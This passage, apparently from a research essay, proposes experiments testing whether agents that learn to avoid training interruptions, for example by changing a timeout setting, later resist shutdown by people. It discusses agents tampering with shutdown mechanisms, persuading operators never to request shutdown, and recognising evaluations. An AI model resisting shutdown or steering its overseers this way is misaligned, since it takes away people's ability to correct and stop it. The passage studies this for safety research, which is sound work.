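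Rates of 1%, 5% and 20% would cover the range from occasional crashes to the share of attempts that ran out of budget early in SWE-Master's training. Agents that can prevent interruptions will soon have fewer of them, so the random group's interruption rate needs to match theirs. At each stage, researchers could apply the current rate from a group with control to the random group. They should choose the affected attempts in advance and end each one when the agent tries to submit. Otherwise, longer attempts would be more likely to be interrupted, and even random interruptions would teach the agent to hurry.

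An agent can also have partial control over whether it is stopped. In some of Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor stops the agent only if its action is worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. Raising the threshold lets the agent make larger mistakes without being stopped, until most of its behavior is unaffected. The simulations also include supervisors that sometimes raise false alarms or miss mistakes. Stops from these supervisors would resemble clock timeouts, which depend partly on the agent and partly on slow machines.

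After training, every copy would face kinds of stop requests it had never encountered, some from a verified person and some with clear priority over the task. Comparing the groups would test the last and weakest of the four premises in the safety argument, that learned avoidance carries over to shutdown by people. If the agents that learned to change a timeout setting also resisted people more than the comparison group did, that would strongly support the premise. If they avoided only timeouts, the habit would look narrow. Anthropic has made a broadly similar comparison for cheating, by training a model on faulty environments and testing it elsewhere.

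The tests would need to measure whether an agent prevents shutdown as well as whether it obeys a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that persuaded its operator never to request shutdown would count as fully compliant in their evaluation. They suggest placing the shutdown mechanism inside the environment, where an agent could tamper with it. Using their developer sessions would also make the test harder to recognize. Other AI models judged the transcripts and gave these sessions an average 79% probability of being an evaluation after the stop request, compared with about 95% for the bug-fixing benchmark and 97.5% for the terminal one. The judges gave real deployment transcripts 81%, so the sessions seemed about as realistic as ordinary use.

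If resistance rose from 5% to 10%, about 430 independent tests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 per group. Tests take little compute compared with training, but thousands of tests on one trained copy would not show whether training another copy would give the same result. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times for each condition, as Cullen and colleagues did with five random starting points.
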